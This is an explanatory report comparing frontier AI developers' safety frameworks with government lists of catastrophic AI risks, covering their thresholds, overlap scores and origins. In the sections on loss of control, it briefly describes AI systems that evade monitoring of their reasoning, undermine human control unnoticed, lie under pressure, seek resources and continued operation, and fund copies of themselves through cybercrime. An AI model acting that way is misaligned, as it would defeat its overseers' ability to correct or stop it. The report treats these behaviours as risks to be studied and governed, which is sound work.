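# How AI developers' safety frameworks and governments' lists of catastrophic AI risks came to agree

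## What the two kinds of list are and how they could come to agree

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 the companies that build them have published documents naming a few extreme dangers to test for, and several governments have written their own lists. A risk domain is one kind of danger on such a list. The lists overlap a great deal, though not completely. Both companies' and governments' lists often include biological weapons, cyberattacks and, under various names, AI systems that escape human control.

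That overlap looks like a reason to trust the lists, since parties with different interests have given much the same answer. It is a weaker reason if one party took its answer from the other, because the agreement would then reflect only one judgement.

### Frontier safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets out the severe risks it tests its most capable models for and what it will do if they appear. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

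Nine of the twelve rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, describes the logic as "if-then" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must take certain steps before releasing it or training it further.

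The "High" level for biological and chemical risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical case. A model reaches it when it gives "novices", meaning people with only a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same people could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common. How much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had is called uplift. A model that repeats what a library holds provides no uplift, but one that can explain to a beginner why an experiment failed may provide a great deal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, gives accurate troubleshooting as one mark of the High level.

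OpenAI cannot test for this by letting beginners build weapons, so it relies on proxies, starting with automated evaluations, followed by trials in which experts try to extract dangerous help, and sometimes tests by outside organisations. The results are seldom conclusive, and OpenAI has treated models as having reached the threshold when it could not rule that out. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Once a model counts as High, OpenAI must meet a set security standard while developing it, and must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders can use it. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. At that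 level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Such rules have affected how companies release models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass as it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees and then to public release. But the company writes the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and can change the rule afterwards. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that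 the Preparedness Framework was under revision, so the levels described above are from its second version.

OpenAI also explains how it decides which dangers to list. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. There must also be a way to measure how close models are to causing that harm. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to undo. These criteria exclude many harms. Discrimination in hiring, for instance, could harm millions of people and still not qualify, because it builds slowly and predates AI.

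### Government lists and their legal force

A government list is any official text that names risk domains for advanced AI. These texts differ in what they can compel a company to do.

Negotiated pledges are not legally binding, though a company that breaks one may damage its reputation. In the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, governments raised concerns about misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and METR counts four more that have joined since.

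A statute is binding, and its definitions determine which dangers its duties cover. California's Senate Bill 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The companion document that OpenAI wrote partly for this law covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in the company's own framework, which suggests that the list a developer writes for the law can differ from the one it writes for itself.

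The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but its definition of "systemic risk" is broad. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and names no weapons. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a detailed guide to complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, lists four specific domains: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the Code must always assess these four and look for others, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet their binding duties under the Act, although the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* includes the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

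Governments also reveal their priorities through what they test. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and an American centre that began as US AISI and became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. A test programme creates no duties for developers. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter say that UK AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce", while praising its technical staff.

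The last kind is the classified assessment, in which officials use secret information to judge a danger. It doesn't bind companies by itself, though it may shape the laws and tests that do, and outsiders cannot check it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. The closest public equivalent is the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which uses graded probabilities to forecast that open-source models would "almost certainly" improve and were "highly unlikely" to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025.

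### The recurring risk domains

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a grouping that governments used before modern AI. The worry is that a model could give a would-be attacker expertise they lack. Developers put most of their effort into biology. OpenAI's reason is that biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones. It consults the US government on nuclear risk.

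The cyber risk is that models could find and exploit software flaws, or run whole attacks, at a scale human attackers could not manage. Because the same skills help defenders repair systems, the thresholds tend to depend on how much of an attack a model can complete unaided and how well protected the target is.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. Some frameworks call it AI self-improvement or machine learning research and development. The harm is indirect, because progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. OpenAI's Critical level for this domain includes a model that achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* does not list this domain separately and treats it as one way of losing control.

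Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Frameworks may list only parts of it, such as autonomy, self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers) or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The Frontier Model Forum notes that this domain, unlike CBRN and cyber, has no historical precedents.

Harmful manipulation is the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour at scale by deception or coercion, for example in an election. It is the least settled of the five. Google DeepMind (2026) calls its threshold for it exploratory, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

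### Four explanations of agreement

Governments may have copied developers. Company staff know the models best, and officials who must write rules quickly have good reason to start from an existing text. This possibility raises concerns about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public, even if no one intends it. The EU Code leaves room for capture in at least one place, its glossary, which defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best.

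Developers may equally have copied governments. A company that has to show a regulator how it handles four named risks will find it easiest to use the regulator's four headings. Such copying can be mere compliance, so it is weak evidence that the company's own experts share the regulator's concern.

The two sides could agree without copying each other if both drew on the same earlier text, group of people or body of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum says that frameworks borrowed from nuclear energy, finance and national security. It also cites official definitions of disaster such as the one in the UK's National Risk Register, under which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Threat modelling, the step-by-step mapping of how an attacker could cause harm, also came from cybersecurity and national security. If this account is right,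 the agreement is genuine, but part of it predates the technology and it owes less to the study of AI than it seems to.

Each side may have reached the same conclusion from its own evidence. Their agreement counts as two separate judgements only if they did, and clear examples are hard to find. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* dates the company's first framework to December 2023, "well before models approached" the capabilities in question. The original list must therefore have rested on forecasts and threat models, which pass easily between companies, universities and ministries, rather than on tests that showed models doing these things. Official evidence is often second-hand too. The ESRB, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, reproduces a UK AISI figure on model performance in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities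 from a financial stability perspective* (2026). A 2026 EU text on EUR-Lex, the Union's law database, bases its warning about cyber risk partly on several developers' view that their coming models may be too powerful for unrestricted release.

More than one of these accounts can be true. Companies and governments could have taken CBRN from a common source, while a company took harmful manipulation from a government. They could also have influenced each other on a single domain over three years.

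### Evidence that separates the explanations

The order of dates is the easiest evidence to collect, but it proves little alone. It can rule out copying from a text that did not yet exist, even in draft, but it cannot show that copying took place. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and the EU Code followed in July 2025, but the order could be the same if both had taken weapons and cyberattacks from older security practice. Publication dates are also a poor guide to who knew what, and when. Drafting the Code's safety chapter took nine months and several rounds of comment from providers, civil society and independent experts, according to a statement by its chairs hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Developers had therefore read versions of the chapter before it was published, and the drafters could read the developers' frameworks. Revisions make the order harder to interpret,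 because a company may be ahead of a government on one domain and behind it on another, and these positions may reverse in the next edition.

Matching wording is better evidence, especially in long phrases. The entries on cyber offence in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* and in OpenAI's later document end with the same examples, in a match too long to be chance: "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". The words alone do not show who wrote them first, but OpenAI states that it wrote its document to satisfy the Code, so the wording passed from the Code to OpenAI. The document's second tier of biological risk, however, repeats almost word for word the High threshold from OpenAI's own framework, including the 2021 baseline. Because the document combines the EU's definitions of the domains with OpenAI's thresholds, neither "copied" nor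 "independent" describes all of it.

An unusual detail that appears in two documents can show that they are linked, even when their wording matches only loosely. OpenAI's entry on loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A legislature is much more likely to have chosen exactly those four crimes than engineers studying how models fail, and OpenAI wrote the document partly for California, so the list probably came from the state's statute. If the 2021 baseline turned up in an official text, it would be equally good evidence that a government had borrowed from a company.

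Participants' accounts are useful mainly when the participants admit that others influenced them. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that Meta's framework informed its own criteria for listing a risk and that its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. A company has little to gain by making this up. Claims of independence or wide consultation deserve more caution because regulators and companies both want credit for them.

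The strongest evidence of how the lists came to agree comes from what happens when one side changes its list. If developers take their domains from a government, they should add or drop a domain when the government does. If both sides depend on a common source, neither need react until that source changes. If each relies on its own evidence, a change on one side should not change the other's list unless the facts have changed too. Even a clear response needs careful interpretation, because a developer may include a domain in one document but not in another. OpenAI's document for regulators includes harmful manipulation, but that was not one of the three categories the company tracked under version 2 of its own framework, and OpenAI says it will keep using that framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

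## How closely developers' and governments' lists match

Companies and governments agree most about weapons and cyberattacks and least about manipulation. Loss of control falls in between because almost every document defines it differently. METR's comparison of twelve company frameworks includes a table of the dangers each one covers. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, ten cover cyberattacks, and six cover automated AI research. Only two, from Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA, cover manipulation.

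Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, is the only developer in the comparison whose framework leaves out weapons. The framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere is not among the ten developers counted for cyberattacks, because malware is only part of that domain. Neither is Naver, whose framework names biochemical weapons and loss of control but not cyberattacks.

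### The lists side by side

Some companies have revised their frameworks since METR compared them. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, so its row in the table below reflects the older version. Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. The update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes new warning levels for less extreme risks but no new domain.

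OpenAI's case is less settled because its Preparedness Framework came under revision in August 2026. But CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November the company still rated the new model "Critical" under its safety framework. Its April 2025 list therefore appears to remain in use.

| List | CBRN | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
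|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Yes | Under study | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | Research only | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes | Exploratory |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misalignment, exploratory | Exploratory |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Within autonomy | Advanced autonomy | No |
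| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Biological, chemical | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | Self-replication | No |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | No | No | No |
| Naver | Biochemical | No | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Malware only | No | No | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Yes | Yes | No | Evading human control | No |
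| US National Security Memorandum (2024) | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | Autonomous malicious acts | No |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Yes | By an AI acting alone | No | Evading control; autonomous crime | No |

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order defined the models it covered by the serious risks they could pose, and gave three examples of such risks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to obtain CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyber operations by finding and exploiting flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. Two years later, California's SB 53 used the same names for these three dangers.

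The National Security Memorandum of October 2024 required US AISI to test, among other things, whether models could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities, as METR notes. No other government text in the table lists automated AI research separately. The federal emphasis had narrowed by June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the centre should examine.

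Other official lists do not fit the columns. UK AISI tests for risks in chemistry, biology, cyber skills and autonomy. It also studies how persuasive chatbots are, but that research does not show that officials rank persuasion alongside weapons. China's national framework, summarised in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), is organised differently. It separates risks inherent in the technology (from models and algorithms, data and systems) from risks in its use (in cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics). Weapons do not appear in these headings, but under real-world risks the 2024 edition warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Comparing headings alone would therefore miss much of the agreement with China.

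How closely the lists match depends as much on which official texts are compared as on how they are read. Chin points to an American risk document that lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems but prescribes no types of risk. Every government row above comes from a text about extreme dangers or national security, the kind most likely to match the companies' frameworks.

### A score for overlap

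The Jaccard index is a simple measure of how closely two lists agree. It is the number of domains the lists share, divided by the number that appear on at least one of them. Lists with nothing in common score 0 and identical lists score 1.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If biological and chemical capabilities count as CBRN, the framework shares two domains with the EU Code, which lists four. The two lists name five different domains in total, so their overlap score is 2/5, or 0.4.

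A careful reader could match the categories differently and get another score. The Code's definition of loss of control mentions self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models", so OpenAI's self-improvement category could count as part of it. The lists would then share three of four domains, and the score would be 0.75. A stricter reader could object that OpenAI's list does not really match CBRN, because OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological threats in a secondary group of "research categories". The lists would then share only cyber, and the score would be 1/6, or about 0.17.

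The result for Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is just as sensitive to how the domains are defined. It names CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and development, and misalignment. If misalignment means the same thing as the Code's loss of control, the two lists share four of the five domains that appear on either list; if not, they share three of six. If machine learning research and development also belongs under loss of control, as the Code's wording allows, the lists match completely.

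The next table applies two rules to every framework that METR compared. The narrow rule treats automated AI research, misalignment, self-replication and autonomy as separate from loss of control, while the broad rule counts them all as loss of control. Under both rules, biological weapons alone are enough for a match on CBRN, and cyber counts for Anthropic because METR lists it.

| Framework | Match with EU Code, narrow rule | Match with EU Code, broad rule |
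|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, OpenAI version 2, Amazon, Microsoft | 2/5 | 3/4 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 3/6 | 4/4 |
| Magic | 2/6 | 3/4 |
| xAI | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Meta, G42, Naver | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| NVIDIA | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Cohere | 0 | 0 |

For the same frameworks, the median of the twelve scores is 0.45 under the narrow rule and 0.75 under the broad one. Both rules are defensible readings of the Code, so someone could publish the higher figure to show that companies and the EU agree, or the lower one to show that they don't.

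The score also penalises developers for tracking additional risks. Under the narrow rule, Meta and OpenAI match the Code on the same two domains, but OpenAI scores lower because it also tracks automated AI research.

A more serious problem is that the score has no natural baseline. A list of three and a list of four drawn from the same five domains must share at least two. OpenAI's 2/5 is the lowest score possible for lists of those lengths, so it isn't evidence of agreement by itself. The fact that the companies and the governments chose from the same five domains does need explaining, because the possible harms of AI run into the hundreds.

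The score also depends on which government list is used. Under the narrow rule, OpenAI's version 2 scores 2/5 against the EU Code, 2/4 against the 2023 executive order and 3/4 against the 2024 memorandum, which, like OpenAI's list, named biology and chemistry and singled out automated AI research. OpenAI's list looks more like the American government's tests of that period than the European rules that followed. However, the separate document that OpenAI wrote for regulators scores 4/4 against the Code.

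### What published comparisons measure

Most published comparisons cover only the companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. They scored each framework on every criterion and gave supporting quotations and reasons.

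The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best peer on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Different graders would also have given somewhat different scores.

In the study, most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. Their frameworks start from predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and do not set out a process for detecting others. Eleven frameworks name biological weapons, but this does not show that eleven companies searched widely and reached the same conclusion, since most of them may have started with that category.

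The Future of Life Institute compared five developers' frameworks with the EU Code and recorded how each developer explains its list. Google DeepMind attributes its domains to "early research" and gives no formal method, and xAI does not describe a process either. Meta gives the clearest account. It defines catastrophic outcomes, then works back to the scenarios that could produce them. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention the Frontier Model Forum and say they consulted experts, so some of what looks like independent judgement came from shared discussion. The institute found no public framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so the apparent agreement covers only developers that publish their frameworks.

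The Frontier Model Forum makes the strongest claim for agreement. Its 2025 taxonomy describes an emerging consensus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and "advanced autonomous behavior", and presents the risks in frontier frameworks as generally acknowledged across jurisdictions. Its evidence for the consensus is that every member's framework includes at least two of the three domains. That is a low standard for consensus, and six members had frameworks when the taxonomy appeared: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

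How closely the lists match depends largely on how broadly the third domain is defined. The broad definition includes AI systems that pursue aims their developers never intended and systems that improve themselves rapidly. According to METR's table, five of the six members cover the domain in this sense. If it included only systems that act against human wishes, only Google DeepMind and Microsoft would qualify, and Microsoft's category measures how much work a model can do unaided. Under the broad definition, the Forum's three domains match the three examples in the 2023 executive order by name. As a trade association, the Forum has an interest in showing that its members and governments already agree, since that weakens the case for imposing a different list. Its summary is still fair for weapons and cyberattacks, where METR's wider sample shows the same pattern.

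Academic lists don't always provide an independent check on developers' lists. Chin analyses six catastrophic risks. He includes CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because developers typically test for them, citing the Forum, so his paper isn't independent support for listing those three. He adds gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, but no developer's framework in METR's table has a category for environmental or geopolitical risk.

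An older comparison, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and others, 2024), identified 314 categories of risk in sixteen company policies and eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China. The categories range from content safety to legal rights. The company policies were mostly rules for users, which ban things like fraud and harassment, so the paper doesn't show how closely companies' safety frameworks match government policy. But its 314 categories give an idea of how many harms the short lists of catastrophic risks could have included.

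### Different thresholds under the same heading

Companies that list biological weapons may still require safeguards at different points. Amazon's threshold is a model that enables someone without expertise to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. OpenAI's High level covers creating the threat but does not mention deploying it. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, sets its threshold at a model that enables a non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent, or an expert to make a new one.

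xAI sets its limit on a different quantity altogether. It has a test set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. A model could know a great deal about weapons and pass, provided it refused reliably. Under Amazon's or OpenAI's framework the same model might trigger stronger safeguards because of what it knows.

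Companies also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search. If those tools come to include rival chatbots, a new model that is only as dangerous as the ones already on sale would add no uplift and so would not cross the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that moving baselines can allow "risk creep", but argues that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer whose competitors take fewer precautions. Stelling and colleagues found several companies that measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let standards decline across the industry.

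Ten frameworks name cyber as a risk domain, but only seven set a capability threshold for it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework listed cyber operations as a subject for investigation but had not yet set a threshold. xAI relied on its basic refusal policy, reasoning that its models had performed below a human professional in outside tests. METR finds no capability thresholds of any kind in NVIDIA's framework.

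The seven levels differ in form. Magic uses numbers, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of finding a previously unknown software flaw. Meta describes outcomes, including an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network. Its cyber outcomes also include scams large enough to cause widespread economic damage, which many readers would call fraud.

The six thresholds for automated AI research are even harder to compare. Anthropic's lower one is a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's High level is a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineering assistant would, measured against 2024. Google DeepMind's automation level requires a model that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost, and Amazon's requires full automation of research, development and deployment.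 A model might pass Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold long before Google DeepMind's or Amazon's, so the companies do not agree on when to act, even though all six name the domain.

The lists differ most on loss of control. Google DeepMind looks for a model with enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control unnoticed, and labels its levels illustrative. Magic describes a model that keeps itself running through cybercrime and spends the proceeds on copies of itself. xAI's example measures are a test of whether a model lies under pressure and a test of flattery, and it accepts a model whose dishonesty rate on the first is below 50%. OpenAI's document for regulators uses three tiers that depend partly on whether a model can evade monitoring of its reasoning, but it calls them exploratory except for self-improvement. California's law has no similar measures because it defines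 the danger by what an AI system does, such as evading its developer's control or committing a serious crime, so flattering users would not count.

### Who would cause the harm

Most of the weapons thresholds concern amateurs. G42 describes someone with only introductory biology, and the 2023 executive order referred to non-experts. The higher levels concern more capable people. Anthropic's second CBRN level covers "moderately resourced state programs", and Meta has separate outcomes for low-skilled and high-skilled groups. The EU Code also includes CBRN accidents, which need no attacker. Safeguards that stop an amateur from getting a recipe do much less to stop a state laboratory or prevent an accident, so the actors a list covers affect which protections make sense.

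The difference is sharpest for cyberattacks. Company thresholds mostly concern a person who uses a model to attack others, although some also cover models that can run an attack without help. SB 53 focuses on the second case. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, that clause excludes an attack on a hospital in which a criminal closely directs the model, even if the damage is enormous. The same attack is a central case in the EU Code's cyber domain, which covers lower barriers for malicious actors. An overlap score would still count a match, because all three lists contain the word "cyber".

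The risk from automated AI research often involves no attacker, because the developer's own staff would be running the dangerous system. Flynn and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind now extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach these capability levels, because a model can pose this risk without any outside customer using it.

Even definitions of manipulation that nearly match can differ on whose manipulation they cover. The EU Code's definition covers distortion of "behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". OpenAI's keeps the phrase about distorting human behaviour, but its examples are influence operations, election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion, and it does not mention individual decision-makers. A model that slowly talked one finance minister into a disastrous decision would fit the Code's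 wording better than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's definition refers to changing beliefs and behaviour in "high stakes contexts" over the course of interactions, which could include the minister's case.

The companies also disagree about whether manipulation belongs on a list. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework left persuasion out because the company's experts considered it "not yet sufficiently understood", according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, and the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises that decision.

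### How much harm counts

The lists differ far more in how much harm they require than in what they call the risks. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's framework sets it at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Model Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as typical of developers' frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Chin uses "catastrophic" for events on the scale of several million deaths.

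An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 but fall short of the severe harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. The framework's capability thresholds might still catch the model involved, since a model that can help novices make a known pathogen could cause an outbreak of any size. But the gap remains for slower or smaller harms. Even the document that OpenAI wrote for SB 53 differs slightly from the law. It refers to "fatalities", while the law also counts serious injuries, although the document presents its figures as examples of severe harm and not as limits.

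Many lists give no number for the size of harm they cover. Google DeepMind's levels depend on additional expected harm "at severe scale". Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the definitions relied on the words "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable threshold. Comparing commitments also requires a probability for each harm. Two companies with identical lists of domains could both promise to prevent a thousand deaths, while one tolerates a 1% annual chance of that harm and the other tolerates a chance a thousand times smaller.

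## Where the categories came from before the first company frameworks

Governments had names for two of the five recurring domains, CBRN and cyberattack, long before chatbots existed. The categories of loss of control and automated AI research came from a small group of researchers, many of whom worked for AI developers. Both officials and researchers wrote about manipulation early, but few company frameworks include it today.

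### Weapons and cyberattacks as official categories

Separate treaties dealt with different weapons of mass destruction. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers nuclear weapons, and conventions of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical ones. Armies and civil defence services had a practical reason to group these weapons, because crews responding to any such attack need detectors, protective suits and a way to decontaminate people. NATO's definition of proliferation covers attempts by states or anyone else to obtain nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, and it names all three treaties.

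OpenAI adopted that definition in the system card for GPT-4, a document that describes the model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran. It released the card with the model in March 2023 and appended it to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A footnote credits NATO with the definition of proliferation. Few links between company and government lists have such direct proof. Nine months before OpenAI published its first framework, it was already dividing weapons risks the way NATO did.

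Cybersecurity also had official bodies before generative AI. In March 2020, for example, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress had created, published a plan for defending the country against cyberattacks.

### The first texts on AI-assisted attacks

The US government was already interested in the subject when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was published. The paper cites a 2016 White House workshop, a 2017 congressional hearing and a 2017 Homeland Security report. The government did not do all of this early work alone, since Carnegie Mellon University shared credit for the workshop.

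"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) had 26 authors, from universities, think tanks, a security company and OpenAI, among others. They sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political security. In the digital domain, they argued that attackers had always had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each one. AI could remove that trade-off, for instance by writing personalised fraudulent emails in bulk. The physical domain mostly covered drones and hijacked vehicles, and biological weapons had no domain of their own.

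Biology appears in the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government and delivered its final report in 2021. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of that report, names five threats:

- AI-enabled information operations
- the harvesting of personal data to target individuals
- accelerated cyberattacks
- attacks on AI systems themselves
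- AI-enabled biotechnology

Under the last heading, the commission warned that AI might help someone engineer a pathogen to be more lethal or to target a particular genetic profile. It worried mainly about rival states, especially China with its large genetic databases, and it wanted the government to update the National Biodefense Strategy. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons were not among the five threats.

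Most company frameworks describe a different danger, in which a beginner gets expert help from a chatbot. OpenAI's system card is the earliest of these texts to examine that danger. The company began recruiting outside specialists in August 2022, and more than 50 took part. Some of them asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about the four kinds of weapon. They finished their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy.

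The testers judged this help most useful to people without formal scientific training, so the system card already contained the idea of uplift for novices. But many answers were too vague to use, or wrong in ways that could make an attempt fail, particularly when the testers asked for multi-step instructions. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough for a weapons programme, because an attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment that export controls make hard to get.

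Biologists were making a similar argument. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) relied on papers published that year by Sandbrink and by Esvelt and colleagues to make the case for testing models for bioweapons risk. OpenAI's testing had begun the year before, but outside experts did it, and the system card does not record whether they or OpenAI's staff first raised the question of novices. Governments were first to treat biological weapons as a category, but it is unclear whether OpenAI or the biologists first identified the threat from chatbots.

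The evidence on cyberattacks was weaker still in March 2023. NSCAI had warned of attacks that would be faster, stealthier and more automated. The cybersecurity experts OpenAI hired found that GPT-4 could draft convincing phishing emails and explain some software flaws, but performed poorly at building attacks that exploited them. It was also worse than existing tools at finding new flaws. Cyberattacks were therefore included among the dangers because of forecasts and long-standing official concern, well before a model could carry out much of an attack.

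### Why early attention did not secure manipulation a place

Manipulation was as well established in early reports as cyber. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues made it a large part of their political domain, with targeted propaganda and doctored videos as examples. NSCAI listed information operations first among its five threats and warned of systems that could change citizens' beliefs without their noticing. Both reports cite writing by Matt Chessen from 2017. For its warning about beliefs, the commission also cited 2016 Senate testimony by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, so a company scientist's idea had reached an official text years before any company framework.

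Developers, too, were testing models' ability to manipulate people. OpenAI's red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, thought that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. Google DeepMind was also building tests of manipulation, according to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). In one, a game called "Make-me-say", the model must get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

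Even so, most companies later left manipulation out of their frameworks, for reasons of their own. A common source can explain how the domain became available to both companies and governments, but not why most companies omitted it.

### Loss of control and automated AI research

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded harm that AI systems cause without anyone intending it, because a separate literature on AI safety covered accidents. The works they listed from that literature start in 2014. Researchers at the time therefore treated misuse by people and failures of control as separate subjects. None of the five threats NSCAI listed in 2021 was an AI system that copies itself, deceives its makers or improves other AI systems.

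The idea of self-replication comes partly from computer security. OpenAI's system card traces it at least to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread itself from computer to computer. The worry about it in AI comes from theoretical work on power-seeking. Money, computing power and continued operation usually help a system reach its goal, whatever that goal is, so a capable system might seek them even if no one asked it to.

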